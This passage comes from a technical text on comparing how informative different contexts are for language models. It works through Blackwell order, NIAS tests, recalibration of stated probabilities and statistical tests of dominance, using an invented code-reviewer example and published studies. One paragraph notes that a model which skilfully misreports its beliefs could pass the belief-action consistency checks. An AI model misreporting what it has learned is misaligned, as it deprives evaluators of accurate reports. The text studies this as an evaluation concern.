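Tables of real choices are sometimes fully ordered. In the experiment with red and blue balls from the previous section, Caplin and colleagues report how often people gave the answer "49 red" at each reward:

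| Reward for a right answer | When 49 balls were red | When 51 balls were red |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 74% | 40% |
| 40 points | 76% | 34% |
| 70 points | 78% | 34% |
| 95 points | 78% | 28% |

With each increase in the reward, the point moves up, to the left, or both, so on these rounded figures every table ranks above the one before it. People who could earn more gave answers that were not only more accurate on average but also a better guide to what was on the screen, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

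### When the model's payoffs are unknown

The Blackwell order compares sources over all possible payoffs, while an average payoff compares them under only one set of payoffs. A useful intermediate case is when the payoffs that guide the choices are unknown but the choices rule some out. *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments* (Caplin and Martin, 2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every experiment consistent with one set of decisions to be worth more than every experiment consistent with another.

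Their 2020 paper does this for *frames*, different ways of presenting the same facts. Here, a frame is most like an instruction or a page layout, but the mathematics also applies to comparing two context sources. Caplin and Martin assume that the prior and the payoffs are the same under both frames and that the chooser makes the best use of its information. They call one frame's value of information *robustly higher* if its average payoff is at least as high as the other's under every set of payoffs for which both choice tables pass NIAS.

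Once the payoffs are fixed, an experiment that the chooser used optimally is worth exactly what the chooser earned with it. All the experiments consistent with a table therefore have the same value in the problem that produced it. Only the payoffs remain in doubt, so there is no need to check every experiment the chooser might have had.

Let $g$ be what the code reviewer gains by blocking a faulty change instead of merging it, and $h$ what it gains by merging a sound change instead of blocking it. As shown in the previous section, B's table passes NIAS when $h/g$ is between 0.125 and 4.5. For A's table to pass, the ratio must be between 0.43 and 2.33, and for C's, between 0.42 and 12.

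The average payoff is $0.10g+0.05h$ higher under B than under A. This difference is positive for all the allowed payoffs, so B's value is robustly higher. B's advantage over C is $0.15g-0.075h$, which is positive only if $h/g$ is below 2. Ratios from 0.42 to 4.5 pass NIAS under both sources, so this advantage could be positive or negative. We can't tell whether B or C was more valuable to the reviewer without knowing more about its payoffs.

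The general condition says that the difference in average payoff must be a weighted sum of the gaps in the NIAS inequalities, with no negative weights. For B and A, that sum is

$$0.10g+0.05h=0.243\,(0.45g-0.10h)+0.186\,(0.40h-0.05g).$$

The brackets contain two losses, one from switching all of the reviewer's blocks under B to merges and the other from switching all of its merges to blocks. Neither loss can be negative if the reviewer passes NIAS. The weights are the chances that the garbling found earlier changes a "block" to a "merge" (1 − 0.757 = 0.243) or a "merge" to a "block" (0.186). A is therefore the result of applying a mixture of switches that never help to B, so it can't be better than B. Caplin and Martin use the same argument, for any number of actions, to prove that a garbling always implies a robustly higher value.

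The converse holds for two states and two actions, provided there are more than two possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", then $g$ equals $h$ and B is robustly better than C, although neither is a garbling of the other. The two conditions differ more in larger problems. One of Caplin and Martin's examples has three states and three actions, and each action is right in one state. The entries are percentages of all choices.

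| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame F, action 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame F, action 2 | 0 | 22 | 18 |
| Frame F, action 3 | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Frame G, action 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Frame G, action 2 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Frame G, action 3 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

The chooser is right more often under F than under G in every state. Since the choices also imply that being right is better than being wrong, F is robustly better. But when the chooser takes action 2, that action is right 80% of the time under G and only 55% of the time under F, so G's table isn't a garbling of F's. Caplin and Martin estimate from random tables that in about 65% of the pairs that pass NIAS in this kind of problem, one frame is robustly better but no garbling exists. The share drops to about 6.5% when every combination of action and state has its own payoff. Real choosers don't produce random tables, so these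 percentages are weak evidence of how often this will matter for a language model. They do suggest that failing to find a garbling is a poor reason to give up on ranking two contexts when something is known about the payoffs.

Another of their invented examples is closer to a comparison of instructions. People choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one, which offers better access to doctors about half the time. With the usual wording, 80% choose the cheap plan when access is the same and 20% when the expensive plan has better access. With a plain-language description of the costs, the figures are 90% and 70%. Although more people choose the cheap plan with the plain wording, its table is a garbling of the other, so the usual wording informed people's choices better, whatever they value.

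With a language model, the assumption most likely to fail is that the payoffs stay the same. A new instruction could change how willing a model is to block, as the rewording did in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, and the two tables would then reflect different aims. Someone choosing a context for a team usually doesn't need the model's payoffs. They need to know how serious each kind of error is for the team, and they can compute the table of losses above for any such weighting. Caplin and Martin's condition is more useful for judging whether a context helped the model achieve its own aims, when there is reason to doubt that the prompt states those aims.

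### Recovering the whole experiment with simple bets

Ranking two revealed experiments compares two lower bounds, and the underlying information may rank differently. Suppose that under source A the reviewer still blocks half of all changes, but with varying confidence. For a tenth of all changes, it finds strong evidence of a fault and puts the probability at 94%. For another four tenths, it puts the probability at 64%. The average across blocked changes is 70%, so A's table stays the same. Under B, suppose the reviewer puts the probability at 82% every time it blocks. B's revealed experiment ranks above A's. But if a wrong block is nine times as bad as a missed fault, blocking reduces the expected loss only when the probability of a fault is above 90%. B's information is then worthless, while A's reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.46.

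The experimenter can reveal such differences by asking about more than one cost ratio. Lu (2015) proved in *Random Choice and Private Information* that an analyst who observes all of a chooser's choices between pairs of options can recover the whole distribution of the chooser's beliefs. The proof requires the chooser to maximise expected payoff and to have the same information in every problem, as in the fixed-information model of the previous section.

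Lu's main tool is a choice between an option and a certain payment, with the payment varied. With two states, one bet is enough. The reviewer chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the change is faulty and a certain payment of $t$. It should take the bet whenever its probability of a fault is above $t$. The share of changes for which it takes the bet is therefore the share of its beliefs above $t$, and moving $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the full distribution of its beliefs. Varying the penalty for a wrong block also works, since a penalty of $k$ puts the threshold at $k/(1+k)$.

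The steady source from the first section, which is always right 80% of the time, and the all-or-nothing source, which reveals the state with probability 0.4, would give these results:

| Certain payment | Share taking the bet, steady source | Share taking the bet, all-or-nothing source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

Adding up these shares also gives the value of each source. If $p$ is the reviewer's belief,

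$$\int_t^1 \Pr(p>x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}[\max(p-t,0)],$$

which is the expected payoff of a decision with action threshold $t$. For the steady source at a threshold of 0.5, the share is 0.5 from there up to 0.8, and the area is 0.15, as in the earlier table. For the all-or-nothing source the area is 0.10. With two states, comparing these areas at every threshold is enough to rank two contexts, as in the first section. Lu's version for any number of states also compares problems in which several bets compete with the fixed payment, because single bets can identify the information but can't establish the order by themselves.

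Lu's method doesn't require a record of which changes were faulty. Without such a record, a single decision problem reveals very little. A reviewer that blocks half of all changes might be perfect, or it might be blocking at random. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) studies when overall choice frequencies are consistent with *some* information, given the payoffs and the prior. Suppose half of all changes are faulty and a wrong block is five times as bad as a missed fault. The reviewer should then block only when a fault is at least 5/6 likely. It can do so for at most 60% of changes, because at that share the blocked changes could already include every faulty one ($0.6\times5/6=0.5$). A higher share would show that the reviewer was making mistakes, but any share from 0 to 60% is consistent with some information.

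Leaving out the states is risky with a language model. Lu infers better information from more varied choices, assuming that choices vary only because beliefs do, but a model's choices also vary because the software samples its words at random. A reviewer that ignores the text and takes the bet with probability $1-t$ would appear, from its overall frequencies, to have beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would be good information. When the experimenter separates the faulty changes from the sound ones, the frequencies are the same for both, which shows that the reviewer has no information.

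Recording the state also lets us check the beliefs. Of the changes where the reviewer takes the bet at 0.6 but not at 0.7, between 60% and 70% should be faulty. Lu gives a general test of this kind and shows that it coincides with checking the NIAS inequalities.

Lu leaves incomplete data to later work. A real sweep would use perhaps ten thresholds, each with its own runs, and could not distinguish beliefs that fall between two neighbouring thresholds. Nobody appears to have published such a sweep for a language model. The method's weakest point is its assumption that the model's information stays fixed across thresholds, because a model that reads the log differently when the stakes are higher would give shares that don't fit any single set of beliefs.

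### GPT-5.2 and distorted comments

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) is one of the few published studies of language models that report how often a model chose each action in each state under several versions of the same text. Zhao and Abdi had GPT-5.2 and three other commercial models label comments from YouTube, X and Reddit as hate speech or not. The models judged 200 harmless comments and 200 hateful ones at each of eleven noise levels. The noise level, which ranged from 0 to 1, was the probability that a program would damage any given word by shuffling, replacing, deleting or inserting characters.

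Zhao and Abdi used these data to estimate each model's cost of information, but the estimates were not very stable. With 400 comments per level, the estimated cost was 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-5.2. With 1,000 comments and the same mixture of distortions, the order reversed, with 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.35 for GPT-5.2. Zhao and Abdi also assumed payoffs for the models and report that, under these payoffs, all four pass a version of NIAS.

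They didn't compare the noise levels in Blackwell's order. The comparison below is a new calculation from their published rates for GPT-5.2. It is a good test case because the program damages words without regard to whether a comment is hateful, so the intact text certainly ranks higher. (Two damaged sets needn't be exactly ordered, since a second round of damage can hit the same word twice.)

Without noise, GPT-5.2 answered "not hate" for 88% of harmless comments and 11% of hateful ones. These rates determine a hit-rate curve, with both axes showing how often the model answers "not hate". The last column shows how far each noisy table lies below that curve, and a minus sign means the table lies above it.

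| Noise level | Harmless: "not hate" | Hateful: "not hate" | Distance below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.140 | −0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.135 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.885 | 0.185 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.840 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.210 | 0.013 |
| 0.6 | 0.890 | 0.230 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.870 | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.935 | 0.460 | −0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.530 | 0.032 |
| 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.790 | −0.008 |

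Seven of the ten noisy tables rank below the noise-free one. For example, someone with the noise-free verdicts could imitate noise level 0.2 by changing 3.9% of the "not hate" labels and 3.3% of the "hate" labels.

The other three are formally incomparable with it, but by tiny margins. At full noise, GPT-5.2 flagged only 46 comments as hate speech, and 42 of them (91%) were hateful, compared with 88% of those it flagged without noise. If these figures were exact, a moderator who needed to be very sure before removing a comment would do slightly better with the garbled text. But the margin of 0.008 is smaller than the standard error of the 0.980 alone, about 0.010, and if GPT-5.2 had flagged two more harmless comments, the table would have been below the curve. At level 0.1, one more would have been enough.

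Some of the apparent rankings are just as uncertain. Levels 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 are below the curve by less than one standard error. Level 0.5 also ranks above level 0.4 because GPT-5.2 did better on both kinds of comment at level 0.5, probably by chance, even though more words were damaged. An experimenter who ran only the garbling program on these tables would get definite answers, but another sample could reverse several of them.

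A more serious problem is that Zhao and Abdi sent several comments per request. They found that a model that noticed one hateful comment was more likely to label its neighbours as hateful too, and to reduce this effect they put comments with the same true label together. But then the neighbours carry information about the state. When a hateful comment is too damaged to read, the model may be able to judge it by a legible one next to it. The tables therefore show what GPT-5.2 concluded from batches of similar comments, and they probably overstate what it could extract from one comment alone, especially at high noise. Verdicts within a batch also aren't independent, so the true standard errors are likely to be larger than the ones above. Sending each comment in a separate request would have avoided both problems.

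## Ranking two contexts from the probabilities the model states

A "block" from the code reviewer doesn't show whether the reviewer put the probability of a fault at 64% or at 94%. Lu's series of bets would show it, but ten thresholds take ten times as many runs. Asking the reviewer directly for the probability takes fewer runs than the bets. The answer can take many values, so a table of answers by state may show more of what the model extracted than a table with two verdicts. However, the stated probabilities may be on the wrong scale, and they may not be the beliefs behind the reviewer's verdicts.

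### Calibration and recalibration

A model's stated probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the state occurs. For example, 80% of the changes that a calibrated reviewer rates at 0.8 are faulty. Suppose the invented reviewer rates 1,000 changes, half of them faulty, once with source A (the change alone) and once with source B (the change and its test log).

| Source | Stated probability of a fault | Changes | Faulty changes | Observed frequency |
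|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 100 | 94 | 0.94 |
| A | 0.85 | 400 | 256 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.15 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.02 | 450 | 50 | 0.11 |

The reviewer is overconfident under both sources. *Recalibration* replaces each stated number with the observed frequency of faults among the changes that received it, so a stated 0.95 under B becomes 0.82.

Recalibration is legitimate because Blackwell's order doesn't depend on what the signals are called. Each stated number is a signal, and the last column gives the posterior after that signal. A reviewer that answered 0.6 wherever it now answers 0.95 would sort the changes into the same groups and have the same last column. Recalibration therefore lets us judge how well the stated probabilities distinguish faulty changes from sound ones, separately from whether their scale is right. Like the verdicts, the recalibrated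 probabilities rank no higher than the information the model extracted.

With real data, the main danger is having too many different numbers. If the reviewer gave every change its own number, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and even random answers would look like perfect information. The experimenter can group neighbouring numbers, which is a garbling and so can't make a source more informative than it is. Alternatively, one can fit a smooth curve, such as

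$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ the corrected one. A slope $\alpha$ below 1 means that the statements are too extreme. Either way, the experimenter should estimate the correction on one set of changes and apply it to another, and do so separately for each context, because a longer text may make the model more confident without making it better informed.

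*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictured white blood cells were cancerous, before and after practising with an image classifier's predictions. One group saw cautious probabilities. The group's calibration error, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and its average slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. These people might have learned which cells were hard to judge, or they might only have become more cautious about all of them. Recalibration undoes a uniform shift towards caution, so any remaining improvement must come from telling the cells apart better. After recalibration, the later judgments were barely more informative than the earlier ones, and the gain was no larger than in a group that had seen only yes-or-no predictions. The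 researchers made this comparison by eye from a graph, without a significance test. A context could similarly improve a language model's calibration without giving it any more information about the state.

### Comparing the statements at every threshold

With two states, calibrated probabilities allow the same comparison of areas as Lu's bets, this time using the cumulative distribution $F(p)$, the share of changes with a probability of at most $p$. The area under it up to threshold $t$ is

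$$S(t)=\int_0^t F(p)\,dp=\mathbb{E}[\max(t-p,0)].$$

In the code review example, if blocking is worth $p-t$ and merging is worth 0, $S(t)$ is the gain from using the probabilities instead of blocking everything. One source ranks above another exactly when its area is at least as large at every threshold. The areas for A and B after recalibration are as follows.

| Threshold | Area for A | Area for B | B minus A |
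|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 0.224 | 0.265 | 0.041 |
| 0.82 | 0.332 | 0.320 | −0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0.404 | 0.400 | −0.004 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The areas must agree at a threshold of 1, because both sets of posteriors average to the prior. If they differ, either the recalibration is wrong or the two samples contain different shares of faulty changes.

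B is better at most thresholds, but A is slightly better between 0.79 and 0.94, so the two are incomparable. B ranked above A on the reviewer's verdicts alone because the verdicts don't show that the reviewer had strong evidence about a few changes under A.

### The size of the difference

Calling A and B incomparable leaves out that B's advantage is much larger than A's. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) measures the size of such advantages with the *informativeness gap*, the largest payoff advantage that one forecaster gives over another in any decision problem. The paper allows only problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two states, because otherwise multiplying all payoffs by ten would make any gap ten times as large.

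For calibrated forecasts, the gap is twice the largest difference between the areas:

$$\text{gap}(B,A)=2\max_t\,[S_B(t)-S_A(t)].$$

Only one threshold matters because every allowed problem is a mixture of simple choices, each with a single threshold, and a mixture can't have a larger advantage than its best component. The factor of 2 comes from problems in which the payoffs of the two actions move in opposite directions. For example, at a threshold of 0.3, blocking could earn 0.7 for a faulty change and −0.3 for a sound one, while merging earns −0.7 and 0.3. The best use of A's statements then earns 0.20, and the best use of B's earns 0.37.

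The gap of B over A is therefore 0.17, and the gap of A over B is 0.024. For scale, perfect information has a gap of 0.5 over no information when the odds are even. One source ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's order exactly when the other's gap over it is zero. If both gaps are positive, the sources are incomparable, and the gaps measure how much someone could lose by choosing either one.

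Feng and colleagues also define the gap for forecasts that aren't calibrated. They assume that the decision maker takes each stated number at face value, as a program would if it blocked every change that the reviewer rated above 0.9. The calculation is simple in practice. At each threshold, block the changes rated above it, average $y-t$ over the blocked changes and 0 over the rest (where $y$ is 1 for a faulty change and 0 for a sound one), and compare the averages for the two sources. Twice the largest difference is the gap. (The formula that Feng and colleagues print for estimating it from a sample omits the factor of 2 in their theorem, so it gives half the gap.)

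| Gap | Numbers taken at face value | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.185 | 0.170 |
| A over B | 0.143 | 0.024 |

Most of A's apparent advantage came from the changes rated 0.95 under B, and it disappears after recalibration. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would block all of these changes, even though only 82% of them are faulty. A two-row conversion table fixes this problem, so replacing B with A would be a poor remedy.

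Feng and colleagues construct a more extreme case. A forecaster gives 0.49 whenever the state will occur and 0.51 whenever it won't. Someone who trusts these numbers and decides at a threshold of 0.5 will be wrong every time, but after recalibration the forecasts are perfect. They use this case to prove that no measure can faithfully track the gap in value between stated and recalibrated forecasts and also stay nearly constant when the stated numbers change slightly. Models that often answer close to 0.5 are therefore hard to compare at face value.

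The researchers tried the measure on four language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices. They report that in most comparisons one model was at least nearly as good as the other at every threshold, and that the gap could separate models when standard measures tied or disagreed. They also tested six common recalibration methods, several of which made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial share of cases even while reducing the average calibration error. Replacing each stated probability with the true frequency of the event can't make forecasts less useful, but merging different probabilities or fitting the wrong curve can. An experimenter should therefore check on new items that a recalibrated source isn't worse than the original at any threshold.

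### All proper scoring rules at once

Many evaluations compare forecasts by a single score. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster maximises on average by reporting their true belief. One example is $1-(p-y)^2$, a version of the Brier score. After recalibration, B scores 0.874 and A scores 0.797, so B ranks higher.

Other proper rules can give a different result. Each proper rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of decisions at different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the difference between two calibrated sources' scores is twice the net area between their curves, here 0.077. A rule that put all its weight on thresholds between 0.79 and 0.94 would favor A. If one calibrated source scores at least as well as another under every proper rule, it does at least as well at every threshold, so it ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order.

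*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* proposes checking all proper scoring rules in this way when the payoffs are unknown. In one demonstration, five image models read chest X-rays to predict the results of two blood tests. One model had slightly more value than the others under the Brier score, and the researchers tested whether it also led under many other payoff functions. Their procedure also works for signals that are not probabilities. It trains a program to predict the state from the signal and measures the payoff of the best action given each prediction. This program replaces Bayes' rule, so it must be calibrated and tested on data it hasn't seen.

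The paper's measure of a signal's value over a baseline is also useful for comparing statements with verdicts. If $R(V)$ is the best average payoff for someone who sees only $V$, the amount that the reviewer's verdicts add to its stated probabilities is

$$R(\text{statement and verdict})-R(\text{statement}).$$

If this is zero for every set of payoffs, the verdicts contain nothing about the state that the stated probabilities lack.

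### Whether the stated number is the belief behind the choice

Suppose the reviewer states a probability of 0.7 for every change in two groups, then blocks the first group and merges the second. If that probability reflected everything the reviewer had learned about each change, its reason for treating the groups differently would be unrelated to the faults, and both groups would contain the same share of faulty changes. If the blocked group contains a larger share, the verdicts provide information about the faults beyond the stated probability.

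In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test that doesn't require knowing the model's payoffs. They show that the test holds even for decision makers who choose partly at random, as long as better options are consistently more attractive to them. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks: detecting heart disease, detecting diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

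All 16 combinations of model and task failed. The researchers also measured how much adding the model's action to its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis. It reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other three models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16% across models, and close to zero in several other combinations. These results are good evidence that the stated probabilities leave out some information, but there is less evidence that they usually leave out much. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help, as expected, because relabelling a number can't add information to it.

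Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability went with choices better suited to a sick patient. It clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one (Llama-4 Scout on fever). So the stated probabilities were usually related to the choices, even when they didn't fully account for them. A model that skilfully misreported its beliefs could pass both checks, so passing them would not prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly.

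In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number per case could predict how a model answers many questions about it. They tested nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked for a probability or a rating of likelihood and 13 asked for a decision.

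Twelve of the decisions were four problems, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of one third, for example, the researchers told the model in one version to act if the probability was at least 33.3%. In another they offered a bet that would gain 2 points or lose 1, and in the third they said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In general, a bet that gains $r$ points or loses 1 has a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. Someone who maximises expected payoff would give the same answer to all three versions of a problem.

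The strongest models came close to doing so. A single probability they stated captured over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got by using all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to take the equivalent action in another version. They still tended to act more often as the inferred belief rose, but the point at which they switched depended on the wording. The probabilities such a model states may give a reasonable idea of which changes it finds suspicious, but applying a threshold to them won't reproduce its decisions.

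These results are more encouraging than those of Yamin and colleagues, partly because the two studies measure different things. The 90% figure measures how well the stated probability predicts the model's other answers, whether or not those answers are right. A ranking of contexts depends instead on how well it predicts the true state. Smolin and Wilder ran a test of that kind and found only small violations for capable models, but the test was easier to pass because it used a belief inferred from all 16 answers, including the decisions. All four thresholds were also one third or lower, so the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that require near certainty, where A had its advantage over B.

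Another of their experiments suggests a less worrying explanation for some of the failures. Two models each started reasoning about the same case five times and gave five probabilities from each start. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the starts. A model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations about one patient. If it gives its probability in the first and its diagnosis in the second, the diagnosis comes from a separate attempt and can add information about the patient, even if the model acts on its belief perfectly each time. Asking for both in the same conversation avoids this, but stating the probability first may influence the diagnosis.

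Neither study compared two contexts. If a model is worse at putting its belief into numbers after a long log than after a short summary, its stated probabilities will understate the log's value more than the summary's. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

### Combining several statements

A model's answers vary between conversations, so an experimenter may want to combine several of them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply Blackwell's theorem to groups of language models. They show that the result of a vote or debate is a garbling of the models' pooled private information, so no vote or debate can rank above that pool. They acknowledge that only this application of the theorem is new. Their result compares ways of combining answers, not contexts or prompts, but it implies that the average of five stated probabilities ranks no higher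 than the full list.

The paper also proposes multiplying the models' estimated probabilities and reports better results than voting and debate on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Multiplication is correct if the models start from equal odds and their information is independent given the state. Repeated answers from one reviewer about one log aren't independent in this sense. Two answers of 0.8 would combine to 0.94, although the second reading of the log provided no new evidence. It is safer to average the answers, recalibrate the averages, and use the same number of answers for each context.

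### When to use statements and when to use choices

Stated probabilities are the better starting point when many people with different payoffs will use the model's output, or when a program will apply its own threshold to the number. They need only one question per item and can show differences in confidence that verdicts don't show. The case for them is strongest when the model is capable and a pilot finds that its verdicts add little information to its recalibrated probabilities. Even then, a ranking based on stated probabilities applies to the model's decisions only if the model gets the same information from the text when it acts as when it states a probability.

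The model's choices are a better basis for ranking than its stated probabilities when the model will make the decision, because choices also reflect mistakes in turning a belief into an action. A later section separates these from mistakes in the belief itself. Choices are also better for models that react strongly to wording, and when there is reason to suspect that a model misreports what it has learned.

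Sometimes the verdicts rank two contexts that the statements leave incomparable, as with A and B. The statements then usually provide the fuller picture, and the two gaps show how much is at stake. A reversal, in which the verdicts and the statements rank the contexts in opposite orders, is harder to interpret because verdicts and statements each give only a lower bound on what the model extracted. In that case, the experimenter can treat each combination of a stated number and a verdict as one signal, and recalibrate the combinations. Under each context, the pair ranks at least as high as the number or the verdict alone. If the pairs rank the contexts, that ranking is the best available evidence of which text gave the model more information. Otherwise, the contexts should count as incomparable.

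Someone who only needs to choose a context can compare contexts using the output the software will act on. A team that applies its own threshold to the invented reviewer's recalibrated probabilities should usually supply the test log. However, if wrongly blocking a change is about 4 to 15 times as bad as missing a fault, the team does slightly better without the log, even though source B contains everything in source A.

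## Deciding whether a ranking is established

The garbling program gives a definite answer on estimated choice tables even when the data don't support one. Suppose someone tests source B, the change with its test log, on two separate samples, each with 200 faulty and 200 sound changes. Both estimates come from the same true table, so they ought to tie. But the program would rank one above the other about 60% of the time and classify them as incomparable about 40% of the time.

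An experimenter therefore needs four possible conclusions:

1. One context ranks higher, because it is at least as good at every threshold and chance is an unlikely explanation.
2. The two are equivalent within a stated margin, because each can imitate the other with an error smaller than a limit chosen beforehand.
3. They are incomparable, because each is better at some threshold by more than chance would explain.
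4. The data cannot tell.

A claim of equivalence needs its own evidence. An experimenter would need about 1,100 changes per state for each copy to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that two copies of source B agree to within 0.05 in each state. With 200, the experimenter would probably reach the fourth conclusion.

### Failing to reject dominance

There seems to be no standard test of the Blackwell order between two estimated choice tables. The nearest test, from Han, Kaido and Magnolfi's *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024), checks whether players in a game know at least as much as some baseline. The paper applies it to 1,810 American airline markets, sorted into 16 types, to check whether airlines with a hub at an airport know their rivals' circumstances. The null hypothesis is that they do. The test rejected this in two market types under a conservative correction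 for multiple tests, and in seven under a less conservative one. In the other nine types, the airlines may have the knowledge, or there may be too little data to show that they lack it.

One income distribution *stochastically dominates* another if, at every income level, the share of people earning that much or less is no larger than in the other. In *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, Davidson and Duclos (2006) point out that the usual tests take dominance as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data reject it. With a small sample, such a test may fail to reject dominance even when it is false. Davidson and Duclos instead take non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it leaves only dominance.

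This is easy to do for the reviewer, which has two states and two verdicts. One table ranks above another exactly when the other's two posteriors lie between its own. The probability of a fault is 0.11 after "merge" and 0.82 after "block" under B, 0.300 and 0.70 under A, and 0.296 and 0.92 under C. The table below shows each difference between posteriors, in log-odds, divided by its standard error. It assumes 200 changes per state, one review of each change, and independent samples for the two sources. Positive numbers support the claim.

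| Claim | After "block" | After "merge" |
|---|---|---|
| B ranks above A | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| C ranks above A | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| B ranks above C | −2.8 | 5.2 |

To establish a ranking at the 5% level, both numbers must exceed 1.64. Running two tests requires no correction, because both have to succeed. The ranking of B above A passes. C also ranks above A in the exact tables, but this sample is too small to establish that, and an experimenter would need about 37,000 changes per state to have an even chance of doing so. If the null hypothesis were instead that C ranks above A, it would usually not be rejected, with either 200 changes or 20.

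Showing that two sources are incomparable requires rejecting dominance in both directions. A single failure is enough to reject dominance in either direction, so checking two places makes a false rejection more likely, and the limit rises to 1.96 to compensate. B and C pass this test for incomparability.

### Resampling over many thresholds

Stated probabilities produce many posteriors, so the experimenter has to compare two whole curves. Economists call the previous section's comparison of areas second-order dominance. Davidson's *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* extends the non-dominance test to this case. *Statistical inference of convex order by Wasserstein projection* (2024) directly tests the equivalent relation between two distributions and measures how far they are from satisfying it. However, a sample of a model's answers gives only estimated posteriors, and these tests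 don't by themselves account for the estimation error.

Davidson and Duclos prove that, for continuous distributions, a test with non-dominance as its null hypothesis can't establish dominance over the full range. At thresholds close to 0 or 1, hardly any signal changes the decision, so the two sources are worth almost the same and no sample can show that one is better. According to *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018), the most powerful test of unrestricted non-dominance rejects the null at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data.

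Testing a restricted range of thresholds avoids this problem. Davidson and Duclos report the widest range over which the test rejects non-dominance, and treat the end of that range much like the end of a confidence interval. For two contexts and two states, a workable procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the range of thresholds and the margin for equivalence before looking at the results.
2. Compute the difference in value between the sources at the ends of the range and at every posterior that either source produces inside it. The difference runs in a straight line between these points, so no others are needed. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) gives the corresponding result for forecasts.
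3. Draw items with replacement within each state, using the same items for both contexts. Redo the grouping, the recalibration and the garbling program on each of a few thousand resamples.
4. At each threshold, divide the resampled difference's distance from the original difference by its standard error, and record the largest result in each resample. Let $c$ be the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. The joint interval at each threshold is the original difference plus or minus $c$ standard errors.
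5. If the whole band is above zero, the first source ranks higher over that range. If it is above zero in one place and below in another, the sources are incomparable. If it stays within the margin, they are equivalent for the decisions tested. Otherwise the data can't tell.

A band can be both above zero and within the margin, which means one source is better, but by too little to matter.

This procedure combines parts of existing tests of dominance, and nobody appears to have checked its error rates on choice tables from language models. Davidson and Duclos's simulations suggest that such tests reject too rarely when samples are small. In a borderline case where their test should have rejected 5% of the time, it rejected 0.5% of the time when the larger sample had 16 observations, 3.3% when it had 256 and 4.4% when it had 4,096. They got better results by adjusting the two estimated distributions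 just enough to make them meet at one point, then resampling from the adjusted pair.

The experimenter must also fix the number of items in advance, because adding more until a result appears makes false positives more likely. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that allow continuous checking instead. An imaginary gambler bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair or worse if it were true, and the test rejects at the 5% level once the gambler has multiplied the starting stake by 20. In one simulation, the betting test needed 117 observations on average to reject a false claim of dominance. The best conventional test needed 126, and it didn't control false positives under repeated checking. Establishing dominance was again harder than rejecting it, because the betting tests for establishing it require a restricted range and a minimum gap between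 the curves.

### Why small samples look informative

Estimates of a source's value are usually too high. Chance makes the observed share of faulty changes a little higher in some groups and lower in others, which spreads out the estimated posteriors. This false spread raises the estimated value because the best available payoff is a convex function of the belief.

Consider a reviewer that ignores the text and puts each change at random into one of several equally likely groups. With half the changes faulty, nobody could use these groups to judge more than 50% of changes correctly. But someone who picked the better action for each group, and scored the result on the same data, would on average seem to do this well:

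| Groups | 200 changes per state | 2,000 changes per state |
|---|---|---|
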